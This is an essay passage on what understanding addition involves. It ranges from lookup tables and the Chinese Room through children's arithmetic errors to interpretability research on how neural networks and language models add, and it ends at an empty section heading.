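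This is closer to a decision about how to use the word "addition" than to a proof. The decision is sensible, though, because it is hard to think of a procedure that meets all his conditions and isn't addition.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests a similar standard for knowledge in general, under which people know Spanish, or the rules of bridge, if they have, roughly, an internal algorithm that answers a large range of questions in a reasonable time. The person who has memorised Book B meets this standard for sums, and a 64-bit adder seems to as well.

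But the person may not realise that the task is addition, like the woman who memorised the adder as squiggles and squoggles. Levesque grants this, since someone could disguise Book B's digits in the same way. He compares the person to Bob, who knows how to speak Alice's first language because he speaks French, but may not know that French is her first language. The comparison understates what the person lacks. Bob is missing one fact about Alice and understands the French he speaks, whereas someone with the disguised Book B doesn't know that the marks stand for numbers and couldn't use them to check a restaurant bill.

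The memorised method can also fail when the task changes slightly. Suppose the sheet has two hundred numbers, and the person keeps going down each column. The running total may now pass 999, but PROC2 returns only three digits, so given 9 and 999 it produces 008. Someone who knew why the method works would see that it needs a fourth digit, but someone who had only memorised it might return the wrong total without suspecting anything. Levesque is right that Book B is easy to adapt, but adapting it requires understanding something the book doesn't teach.

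Understanding can be implicit. In Aaronson's example, a four-year-old has never heard that the order of the numbers in a sum makes no difference, but she wouldn't try to make a stack of books taller by shuffling it. She has some grasp of that fact because she can apply it to things. Levesque's person may have a complete method without knowing what to apply it to.

Levesque's argument therefore supports the claim that this person knows how to add, if we are willing to call it that, but not the claim that the person understands addition. He does not separate the two. At the start of his paper he groups knowing a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent, and writes that he won't need to distinguish them for now.

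### From sums to Chinese

Levesque asks why an unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be easier to fake than the addition of twenty numbers, if nobody can fake even the addition, where the right answer is only twelve digits long.

The step is safe for lookup tables, since a table of conversations would be far bigger than Book A. Šekrst and Skansi report a related objection by the computer scientist Ian Parberry, that computation takes resources in every possible world and Searle's room ignores this. Searle's table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and the man inside would take so long to search it that nobody outside would mistake him for a Chinese speaker.

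But ruling out a table doesn't show that any remaining method is understanding. We know what addition is, so we can recognise each remaining method of doing sums as addition. Nobody has a comparable account of understanding Chinese. Conversation is also more forgiving, in that many replies to a remark will do, while a sum has only one right answer. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Levesque says that such tricks work only in restricted conversations. He may well be right, but that doesn't rule out every other method that falls short of understanding.

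His concession about Book B causes a further problem. If someone can know how to add without knowing that the marks are numbers, then someone might know how to produce good Chinese replies without knowing that they are replies. Searle describes the man who has memorised the rulebook in this way, and argues that the man understands nothing.

### What does a small program have to contain?

Aaronson instead uses lookup tables to argue that anyone who says computers can't pass the Turing Test must appeal to limits on resources such as time and memory. He supposes, generously, that two people might exchange 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would not fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. The question is then whether the resources needed must grow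 exponentially with the length of the conversation or only polynomially, no faster than some fixed power of the length. For addition, the number of gates in the chain grows in proportion to the number of columns, while the table grows exponentially. Aaronson thinks there is little hope at present of proving that conversation requires exponential resources.

Aaronson also discusses a popular reply to Searle. Its proponents concede that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a compact program capable of the same conversation would need representations of concepts and some ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson observes that if they are right, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth has metaphysical significance. He finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

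The adder is a good reason for his caution. Its 320 gates can replace a table of 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows because sums have a regular structure and the wiring follows it. Small size is therefore good evidence that a system uses the structure of its task. For addition, that structure is just place value and carrying, which a circuit can follow without grasping why it works. Language models that converse fluently are also much too small to hold a table of all conversations, so they must rely on regularities, but we can't tell from their size which ones.

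### Could the table be a mind after all?

Levesque and Block assume that a lookup table has no understanding, but McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, does not. He estimates that the number of entries in a full table for an hour's conversation would be about 1 followed by 17,500 zeros, and he allows no shortcuts that would shrink it. He also excludes any table that people filled in by acting out all the conversations, because it would only transmit their thoughts after a delay. He asks readers to leave open the possibility that a computer model of a person could have beliefs and other mental states, whether or not it had conscious experience.

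Suppose there is such a model of Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, updates its store of knowledge, replies, and waits for the next remark. Compilers, which turn source code into a form a machine can run, often speed code up by working out parts of it in advance. In principle, a compiler could create a separate branch for each possible first remark and work out Aunt Bertha's reply and her updated knowledge. It could then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on until it had covered the whole hour of conversation. The result would be a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is Block's table. None of these steps changes what the program does, and McDermott asks at which one it stops being intelligent.

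McDermott also objects to a comparison by the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who liken the table program to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. He thinks they judge the whole computer by one part, as if that part were a person.

The series that leads from full adders to one huge table is a small version of McDermott's argument. It confirms that working out and looking up needn't be sharply divided. But the two ends of the series may still differ, and the machine at the last step does no carrying. The carrying happened earlier, because the compiler had to run the adding method on 11 and 6 before it could fill in their row. Likewise, the model of Aunt Bertha would have to react to every remark before the compiler could store the reaction.

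McDermott calls these transformations perfectly mindless. The rules for rewriting the code are mindless, but they include working out in advance what the model would do. If a table filled in by actors only transmits the actors' thoughts, then a table made from a thinking model presumably only transmits the model's. Still, his argument shows that Block's verdict needs more support than the simplicity of looking something up, since the simplest step in a system may be a poor guide to the rest.

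### A world where nobody knows how addition works

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store facts that experts typed in by hand for numbers up to one hundred, and 200 + 200 produces an error message. Many philosophers in this world say that machines only simulate addition, and one person cites "John Searle's Chinese Calculator Experiment". Other people suggest storing more facts, letting the machine collect facts from the web, imitating evolution, or waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, but nobody tries to find out what addition is.

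The philosophers are right that their calculators play back knowledge they could not have generated, but wrong about machines in general. Their calculators need a method, not more entries or a special material, and the method requires numbers with parts. Yudkowsky notes that a processor can add two large numbers because each one is an ordered structure of 32 bits rather than an opaque label.

The parable is a good warning against concluding from the failures of lookup tables that no machine could do better. It is persuasive partly because the reader already knows the missing method and knows it is short. Nobody knows whether there is a similar method for understanding.

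One of the proposals that Yudkowsky mocks in the parable has since worked. It was to train neural networks to do arithmetic without their creators ever knowing how they do it. Researchers have trained networks to add without giving them a method, and some of these networks first memorise their examples and later switch to a general method. A machine can therefore acquire a method before anyone knows what it is.

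## What would understanding addition take beyond right answers?

A method for sums is better than a store of answers, but it may not amount to understanding. Someone who memorised Levesque's pamphlet could add up any sheet of numbers without realising that the marks on it were numbers. Philosophers disagree about what such a person lacks, and researchers who study children have found a similar gap in classrooms.

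To add 27 and 15, a child adds 7 and 5, writes 2, puts a small 1 above the tens column, and then adds 1, 2 and 1 to get 4. The answer is 42. The method works because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is a ten and two ones, and the small 1 is that ten:

27 + 15 = 20 + 10 + 12 = 20 + 10 + 10 + 2 = 42

A child can put the small 1 in the right place every time without knowing this.

### Grasping the explanation

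That line of arithmetic is an explanation, and on the simplest account a child understands carrying when she grasps it. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends this account for science, saying that people understand a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. This person knows the explanation without grasping it, and so doesn't understand Kepler's laws. Similarly, a child who says "the little 1 is really a ten" because her teacher said so may not understand carrying.

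The account depends on what grasping is, and in 2013 Strevens declined to say. He later proposed that we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024) describes a biology student who learns by rote some formulas for "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes simplified models more accurate. The student gets the standard exercises right but is lost in the endless other cases that call for a different formula. By the same standard, a child grasps what a carry is if she can recognise one in unfamiliar surroundings, such as adding 45 minutes and 30 minutes to get an hour and a quarter, where the exchange happens at sixty instead of ten.

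The adder does better on this account than one might expect. A full adder carries exactly when a carry is due, which looks like perfect recognition of a very narrow kind. Strevens says that recognition doesn't count if it relies on help from other agents, and somebody usually has to turn eleven things into 1011 before the circuit can start. But a coin machine whose racks set the input wires needs no such help. To exclude it, Strevens would have to rely on his remark that recognising something is a kind of inference, and whether a circuit infers anything is as disputed as whether it understands.

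Alison Hills (2016) argues in *Understanding Why* that people who understand why something is so must be able to follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and reason from the explanation to the fact and back again. They must also be able to reason this way about a similar case with different details. That last ability is the hardest to fake by rote. A child who has it could work out how people who count in eights would add 7 and 5. Twelve is one eight and four, so they would write 4 and carry 1.

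Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, treats this ability to handle changes as part of grasping itself. For Grimm, to grasp how one thing depends on another is to be able to anticipate how a change in the second would affect the first. Suppose a woman's knee knocks a café table and her coffee spills. Someone who hears this from a reliable witness knows why the coffee spilled, but may not know whether a gentler knock would have spilled it too. A child with this ability can say that her answer to 27 + 15 will be ten too low if she forgets the carried 1, and ninety too high if she puts it above the hundreds column. If an experimenter forces one of the adder's carry wires to 0, the experimenter can predict how much the output will change, but the adder makes no such prediction.

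Hills and Strevens disagree about whether someone who understands something must be able to put the explanation into words. Strevens discusses Peter Lipton's example of someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. This person may be unable to explain why without the model at hand, but Strevens thinks they still grasp an explanation. I find that plausible for young children too. A six-year-old who swaps ten pennies for a dime at the right moments may well grasp more than she can say.

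### Facts that hang together

Other philosophers emphasize connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Jonathan Kvanvig, for whom understanding is grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, attributes a similar view to Linda Zagzebski, that people who understand something see how its pieces fit together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the same idea to look for understanding in neural networks.

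A child who sees these connections and has worked out that 27 + 15 is 42 can use that result to find 28 + 15, 15 + 27 and 42 − 15. The adder works out every sum from scratch, so adding 11 and 6 doesn't change how it then adds 12 and 6.

The connections still show in the adder's answers, since raising either input by one always raises the output by one, and a person could learn this by studying the circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between what someone understands and the vehicle by which they understand it. A map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding how the streets are laid out, though nobody thinks the map itself understands this. An adder's wiring diagram could likewise help someone see why carrying works.

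### A small kernel

Students who cram can sometimes recite more facts about logic than their professor. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less, perhaps the main idea of the proof and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the rest.

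Wilkenfeld takes this to be what understanding is. One person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate description. He borrows his measure of size from a theory of learning that adds two lengths and tries to make the total small:

total length = length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule

A rule a few words long can describe a long string of alternating 0s and 1s, leaving almost nothing else to store. School addition compresses nearly as well. There are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and a child can work out all their sums from a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

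On Wilkenfeld's account, memorising answers doesn't count against understanding, as long as the person could also work them out. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but could rebuild it from repeated addition. He credits people with little understanding if they only know which button to press on a machine that does the work, because they don't have the compressed description themselves. His definition applies only to persons, so it doesn't address whether the machine understands.

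Compression also makes understanding a matter of degree, as it seems to be in ordinary life. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round, which may count as understanding in a primary school but not in a university seminar. Wei's formal system represents these degrees with numbered levels. The first requires an explanation, and the second is meant to capture a grasp of why that explanation works. For carrying, saying "the small 1 is a ten" might reach the first level, and explaining how place value makes ten ones worth one ten might reach the second.

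### Signs in civilian clothes

Ludwig Wittgenstein approached the question by looking at what people do with sums. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a collection of his later work first published in 1956 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ludwig Wittgenstein*), a child puts down three beans, then three more, and counts them. If the count came to five one day and seven the next, we would say that beans are no good for teaching sums, not that 3 + 3 varies. But if sticks, fingers and most other things did the same, Wittgenstein says, that would be the end of all sums.

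On this view, calculating is a practice with standards of correctness. People teach each other what counts as the right result, correct anyone who gets something else, and, when they count beans, use the result to judge whether one has gone missing. The practice depends on the world being fairly stable, but no single count can overturn it.

Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He comments that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti". Mufti is civilian clothing worn by someone who normally wears a uniform, so he means that numerals must also have a use outside mathematics, such as counting sheep or paying wages. Without such a use, he argues, moving numerals around is not mathematics, just as rearranging chairs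 is not.

The accident may not disqualify the machine, since Kvanvig thinks people can gain understanding by luck. In his example, as Grimm describes it, a joker writes a history of the Comanche without any research, and it happens to be entirely true. Kvanvig says a careful reader would come away understanding why the Comanche dominated the southern plains. Wittgenstein's machine falls short because nobody does anything with its numerals. The same machine on a shop counter would meet Wittgenstein's condition, but only because the shopkeeper would use the numerals.

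Wittgenstein also said that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, takes this remark to capture the core of Turing's argument. *What computing means* sets out a reading by the philosopher Stuart Shanker. In this reading, the standards of correctness belong to the human calculator, and the machine stands in for a narrow part of what that person does. But a person can fail Wittgenstein's test too. The woman who memorised the adder's wiring as squiggles and squoggles fails it because she has no use for her marks and is only rearranging them, as someone might rearrange chairs.

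### Right answers from wrong rules

Teachers often meet milder versions of her. *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Richard Skemp, 1976) uses a distinction that Skemp credited to Stieg Mellin-Olsen. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why, while instrumental understanding is having "rules without reasons". Skemp reports that a teacher asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The pupil answered 300 square centimetres, and explained that area is always in square centimetres.

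Skemp admitted that he had only recently begun to regard the instrumental kind as understanding at all. But he saw why teachers settle for it, since pupils learn a rule faster than a reason and soon have a page of correct answers. He compared the two kinds to ways of knowing a town. Someone who has memorised a few routes gets around well until they take a wrong turn, whereas someone with a mental map can find a way back from almost anywhere.

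Stanley Erlwanger's 1973 case study, *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, shows how far a pupil can progress using incorrect rules. Benny, a twelve-year-old in the sixth grade, had spent years in Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), an American programme in which pupils worked through booklets at their own pace and moved on when they scored at least 80 per cent on a test. He was ahead of many classmates, and his teacher considered him one of her better mathematics pupils.

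In interviews, Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers, so that 2/10 became 1.2, and both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5. He said that .3 + .4 was .07, because each number had one digit after the point, so the answer needed two. That rule is correct for multiplication, where .3 × .4 is .12. Benny had also noticed that some answers he thought equivalent to those in the answer key were marked wrong, and he called looking for the accepted one a wild goose chase. A study of one boy can't show how common such pupils are, but it shows that years of passing marks are weak evidence of understanding.

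Benny's rules were wrong, but he applied them consistently. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, found that many children's mistakes follow a pattern in this way. Their computer program represented a skill as a network of small procedures. It then replaced some of these with faulty versions, or bugs, and looked for a version of the network that gave the same wrong answers as the child. They tried it on about 20,000 test items from some 1,300 schoolchildren. Here are some answers from one of their examples:

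| Sum | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 41 + 9 | 50 | 50 |
| 328 + 917 | 1345 | 1245 |
| 989 + 52 | 1141 | 1041 |
| 66 + 887 | 1053 | 953 |

This pupil carries correctly but never clears the carry. In 989 + 52, the ones column makes 11, so the pupil writes 1 and carries 1. The tens column makes 14 with the carry, so the pupil writes 4 and carries another 1. The first carry is still there, so the hundreds column gets 9 + 2 instead of 9 + 1. Brown and Burton suggest that a child might do this by counting carries on her fingers and forgetting to put the fingers back down.

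This bug never produces a wrong answer with two-digit numbers, because the only carry the pupil uses is the one from the ones column. A teacher could set every such sum without finding the bug. The pupil could have caught the mistake in 989 + 52 without knowing anything about carrying, since 989 is less than 1,000 and 52 is less than 100, so the total must be less than 1,100.

### What does the small 1 stand for?

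Pupils with no bugs may still be unable to say what the digits they write stand for. In the 1980s Sharon Ross interviewed sixty children from the second to the fifth grade. In one task a child counted 25 sticks and wrote the number, and Ross asked what each digit had to do with the sticks. Many said that the 5 meant five sticks and the 2 meant two. Even in the fourth and fifth grades, no more than about half showed that they knew the 2 stood for twenty sticks.

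Some adults have the same difficulty with carrying. For *Preservice Elementary School Teachers' Conceptions of Multidigit Whole Numbers* (2009), Eva Thanheiser interviewed fifteen people training to teach in American elementary schools. Among other things, she asked whether the small 1s in a worked addition and a worked subtraction stood for the same amount. In 259 + 38 the carried 1 is a ten, but in 429 − 34 the 1 written beside the 2 is a hundred. Ten of the fifteen at least sometimes treated digits in the higher columns as plain ones.

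Liping Ma's *Knowing and Teaching Elementary Mathematics* (1999) compared how 23 American and 72 Chinese teachers would teach subtraction with borrowing, which is carrying in reverse. All of them could subtract, but Ma judged that 77 per cent of the Americans and 14 per cent of the Chinese had only procedural knowledge of the topic. The samples are small and Ma didn't choose them to represent either country, but the difference suggests that people can learn to explain why the procedure works without being mathematicians.

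### Counting, cookies and market stalls

Even before they learn to add, children can follow a number routine without understanding what it means. In *Children's Understanding of Counting*, Karen Wynn (1990) asked twenty-four children aged two and three to count objects, and later to give a puppet one, two, three, five or six things from a pile. The younger children could recite number words while pointing at objects, but they could give the puppet the right number only when asked for one, or sometimes two, and they never counted the things out. Children seemed to learn at roughly three and a half that the last word of a count gives the number of objects.

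A pupil can also treat sums on paper as separate from sums about things. Paul Cobb, who studies how children learn mathematics, described a pupil called Auburn who worked out 16 + 9 by counting and got 25. When she did the same sum in columns on a worksheet, she got 15. She agreed that sixteen cookies and nine more would make twenty-five, but maintained that 15 was correct on the worksheet. Her written numerals lacked the use outside mathematics that Wittgenstein thought essential to mathematical signs.

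*Children's Arithmetic Skills Do Not Transfer between Applied and Academic Mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them handled complicated sums well while selling, but they failed problems that were no harder when the problems were written in the abstract form used in schools. Memorised prices didn't explain their success in the market. Among 471 schoolchildren with no market experience, only 1 per cent solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Each group seems to understand part of addition, but not all of it.

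Psychologists call knowing how to carry out a method procedural knowledge, and knowing why it works conceptual knowledge. They used to argue about which comes first. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that each kind tends to improve the other. So Dennett is right that competence can come before comprehension, but comprehension can also help children become competent, as the schools he criticises believe. Neither kind of improvement happens in the adder, because doing sums doesn't change its wiring.

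### Scoring the adder and two children

The table below compares the four-bit adder with two imaginary children on five criteria from these accounts and studies. The entries for the children are what one would expect of typical pupils.

| Criterion | Adder | Child who carries by rote | Child who can explain carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new inputs | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Extends to longer numbers | If someone adds stages | Usually, though bugs may appear | Yes |
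| Detects its own errors | No | Seldom | Often |
| Applies sums to counted objects | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Explains why carrying works | No | No | Yes |

The adder fully meets only the first criterion, on which it does better than both children. It meets the second only in part, because the circuit can't lengthen itself, while a child who runs out of columns can keep writing to the left.

An engineer could improve the adder's score on tests of understanding without making it seem to understand much more. A second circuit could check each answer by subtracting one input from it and lighting a warning lamp if the result didn't match the other input. Coin racks could connect the sums to counted objects. A loudspeaker could play a recorded explanation of carrying in base ten. Hills's demand for explanations of similar but different cases matters because that recording wouldn't explain carrying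 in base eight.

Compression is the hardest of the accounts above to use against the adder. The circuit plainly lacks explanations and a practice of using numerals, which other accounts require. But it has what compression seems to require, a small accurate description and a process that generates a great deal from it. Five gates and an instruction to repeat them 64 times yield about 3.4 × 10³⁸ sums. Judged by the size of the description alone, the adder understands addition better than the child who can explain carrying, because she needs a hundred single-digit sums.

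Wilkenfeld can reject this result because his definition covers only persons. He also requires the compression to be of a kind that people would find useful, but people can use the adder's method to add in binary on paper. The restriction to persons therefore excludes the adder because it is not a person, whatever is inside it.

His definition contains a better reason to deny that the adder understands. The information has to be useful in the context, and the understander needs some sense of which information is relevant. The adder supplies more totals than any child, which is enough if we only want totals, but it supplies nothing about why the small 1 goes to the left or whether a problem about cookies calls for a sum at all. However, the verdict against the adder then depends on which information we want, and hardly at all on how well anyone has compressed it.

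## What do trained networks do when they add?

Researchers have to examine a trained neural network's internal workings to find out how it adds. Since 2023 they have done this with small networks trained only on sums and with language models that learned addition from text. The methods they have found differ from that of the adder, which passes carries from column to column, and the researchers don't always agree with one another.

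### Taking a network apart

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input becomes a list of numbers, each layer combines them into a new list, and the last layer gives a score to every possible answer. During training, a program compares these scores with the right answer, changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers hold back some examples and use them only to test the model, as Google PAIR explains in an online article about a tiny model that adds modulo 67. A network that has memorised its training sums will do badly on the test.

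The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. Researchers can record all of them, but the numbers are unlabeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they do. In probing, researchers fit a simple formula to predict some fact, such as whether a sum has a carry, from the activations at one layer. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes as expected, much as an experimenter can force one of the adder's carry wires. In ablation, they switch a part off, or hold it at its average value, and see what the network can still do.

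Probing gives the weakest evidence. The last digits of two numbers determine whether their ones column carries, so a probe may detect the carry even if the network has only stored the digits.

### A network that learned late

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed point, as hours do on a clock face. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. (Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.) The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55.

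The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. It had memorised the training sums within about 1,400 passes through them but still did badly on the others. Nothing seemed to change for thousands of passes. After about 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Researchers call this delayed success grokking, after a word Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz report that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

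The change inside the network was gradual, although the name "grokking" suggests a flash of insight. Nanda and colleagues identified the patterns the finished network relied on, then measured how well earlier versions of it did with only those patterns, or without them. The general method began to form at around pass 1,400 and was in place by about pass 9,400. The network still had its memorised answers then, and its test accuracy jumped only later, as those faded.

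The memorised answers faded because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than a single method that covers them all. Once the network can get the training sums right in both ways, weight decay pushes it towards the method. With less weight decay, the change took much longer, and with no weight decay or similar penalty, the network never got beyond memorising. With enough training sums, there was no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides the network's circuits into a family that memorises and a family that generalises, and adds that many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

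### 55 + 71 as two turns of a dial

The network's learned method is easiest to picture as a dial with 113 marks, spaced about 3.19 degrees apart. To add 55 and 71, the pointer turns 55 marks from zero (175.2 degrees) and then 71 more (226.2 degrees). The total is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, so the pointer stops at mark 13. The method needs no separate check for whether the total has passed 113, because the dial wraps round.

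A network can store a position on a dial as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If w is the angle between neighbouring marks, the addition formulas from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 55, the cosine is −0.997 and the sine is 0.083. For 71, the cosine is −0.692 and the sine is −0.722. The first formula gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750 and the second gives 0.662, which are the cosine and sine of 41.4 degrees. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

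One dial is not enough, because 14 would score 0.998 against 13's score of 1, and a little noise could reverse their order. The finished network used five dials, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A dial's frequency is the number of marks its pointer moves for an increase of one. Because 113 is prime, every dial has some wrong answer just one mark from the right one, but it is a different wrong answer on each dial. The table shows the scores if all five dials count equally.

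| Marks per step | Score for 13 | Score for 14 | Score for 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 29 and 110 come closest, and they score only about half as much as 13.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 respond almost entirely to a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the final scores, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except those frequencies, the error fell by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions in the activations that hold the cosines and sines for the five dials, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

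### Pizza, and a disguised multiplication

Networks can learn other methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that in 2023 Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza". They also found that one network can use several methods in parallel.

The pizza method starts by averaging the two positions. On a dial with one mark per step, 55 and 71 add up to 13, and their midpoint lies towards mark 63. 0 and 13 also add up to 13, but their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, towards mark 6½. All pairs that add up to 13 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the dial like cuts in a pizza. The network then has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

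Small changes in training can determine which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier results in which networks used three to eight frequencies and learned different mechanisms under different training settings.

Researchers can also miss a simple method by looking for the wrong pattern. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found many frequencies, which suggested that multiplication used a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the extra frequencies to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so we can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few clean frequencies reappear, and the network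 turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Sums are a tiny part of that text, and the model also has to handle ordinary numbers, which don't wrap round.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. In all three, the activations for a number combined a position on a straight line, with larger numbers further along, and positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. On the helix that repeats every 10, 46 is directly above 36.

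To add 36 and 59 in this form, a model can turn each dial separately, without carrying from one to another. The dial that repeats every 100 ends at 95, the one that repeats every 10 moves from 6 to 5, and the one that repeats every 2 shows that the answer is odd.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran pairs of sums that differed in the first number. They copied that number's activations from one sum into the other and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the sum they had copied from. Across 100 pairs, copying the full activations in GPT-J raised the score by as much as 8.34. Replacing them with a helix described by only nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and a smooth curve with no periodic components raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not help.

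In GPT-J, layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position in the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which two helices become one. They suspect that the model uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they haven't observed it doing so, and they say the same of Nanda and colleagues' original clock. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence, which is strong on how the models represent numbers but weaker on how they combine them.

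### Rules of thumb or separate digits?

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, only a "bag of heuristics". *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of these rules of thumb. One neuron might respond when the result is between 200 and 290, and another when the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5. No such neuron can add, but several together can pick out an answer. If one favours odd numbers, another multiples of 5 and a third the nineties, they jointly favour 95.

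This is less different from the helix than it sounds. A neuron that responds to one remainder after division by 5 could also be responding to one position on a dial that comes round every five. The real disagreement is over whether the neurons form an organised whole, and Baeumel and colleagues think they do. (The "modular" in their title refers to separate modules, not to numbers that wrap round.)

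Researchers used 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers with no carries to look for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. Then they swapped activations between pairs of sums. Llama 3 8B correctly gives 578 for 347 + 231 and 773 for 261 + 512. When they copied only the units group's activations from the second sum into the first, the answer became 573, keeping the 57 from the first sum and taking the 3 from the second.

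Over 200 pairs, the swap produced exactly the intended answer this often:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Most of the swaps in the largest model failed, so the groups can't be the whole mechanism. But when a swap did change the probabilities, it mainly raised the probability of the intended digit.

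The model seems to handle carries outside the units group. Baeumel and colleagues copied that group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. If the group had included the carry, the answer should have become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the group supplied the 2 without the carried 1. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found that probes could detect carries in every column of a three-digit sum by about layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yan didn't intervene on the model, so this shows where the carry information is available but not which part of the model uses it.

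The addition also happens late in the network, at the last token. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) prevented the tokens in a sum from exchanging information during roughly the first half of Llama-3-8B's layers. They then let the last token receive information from the others for two layers, and cut it off again. Of the three-number sums that the full model got right, the restricted model got 99.5 per cent right. The model therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers early on and the third later, as most people would.

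### What the model says it did

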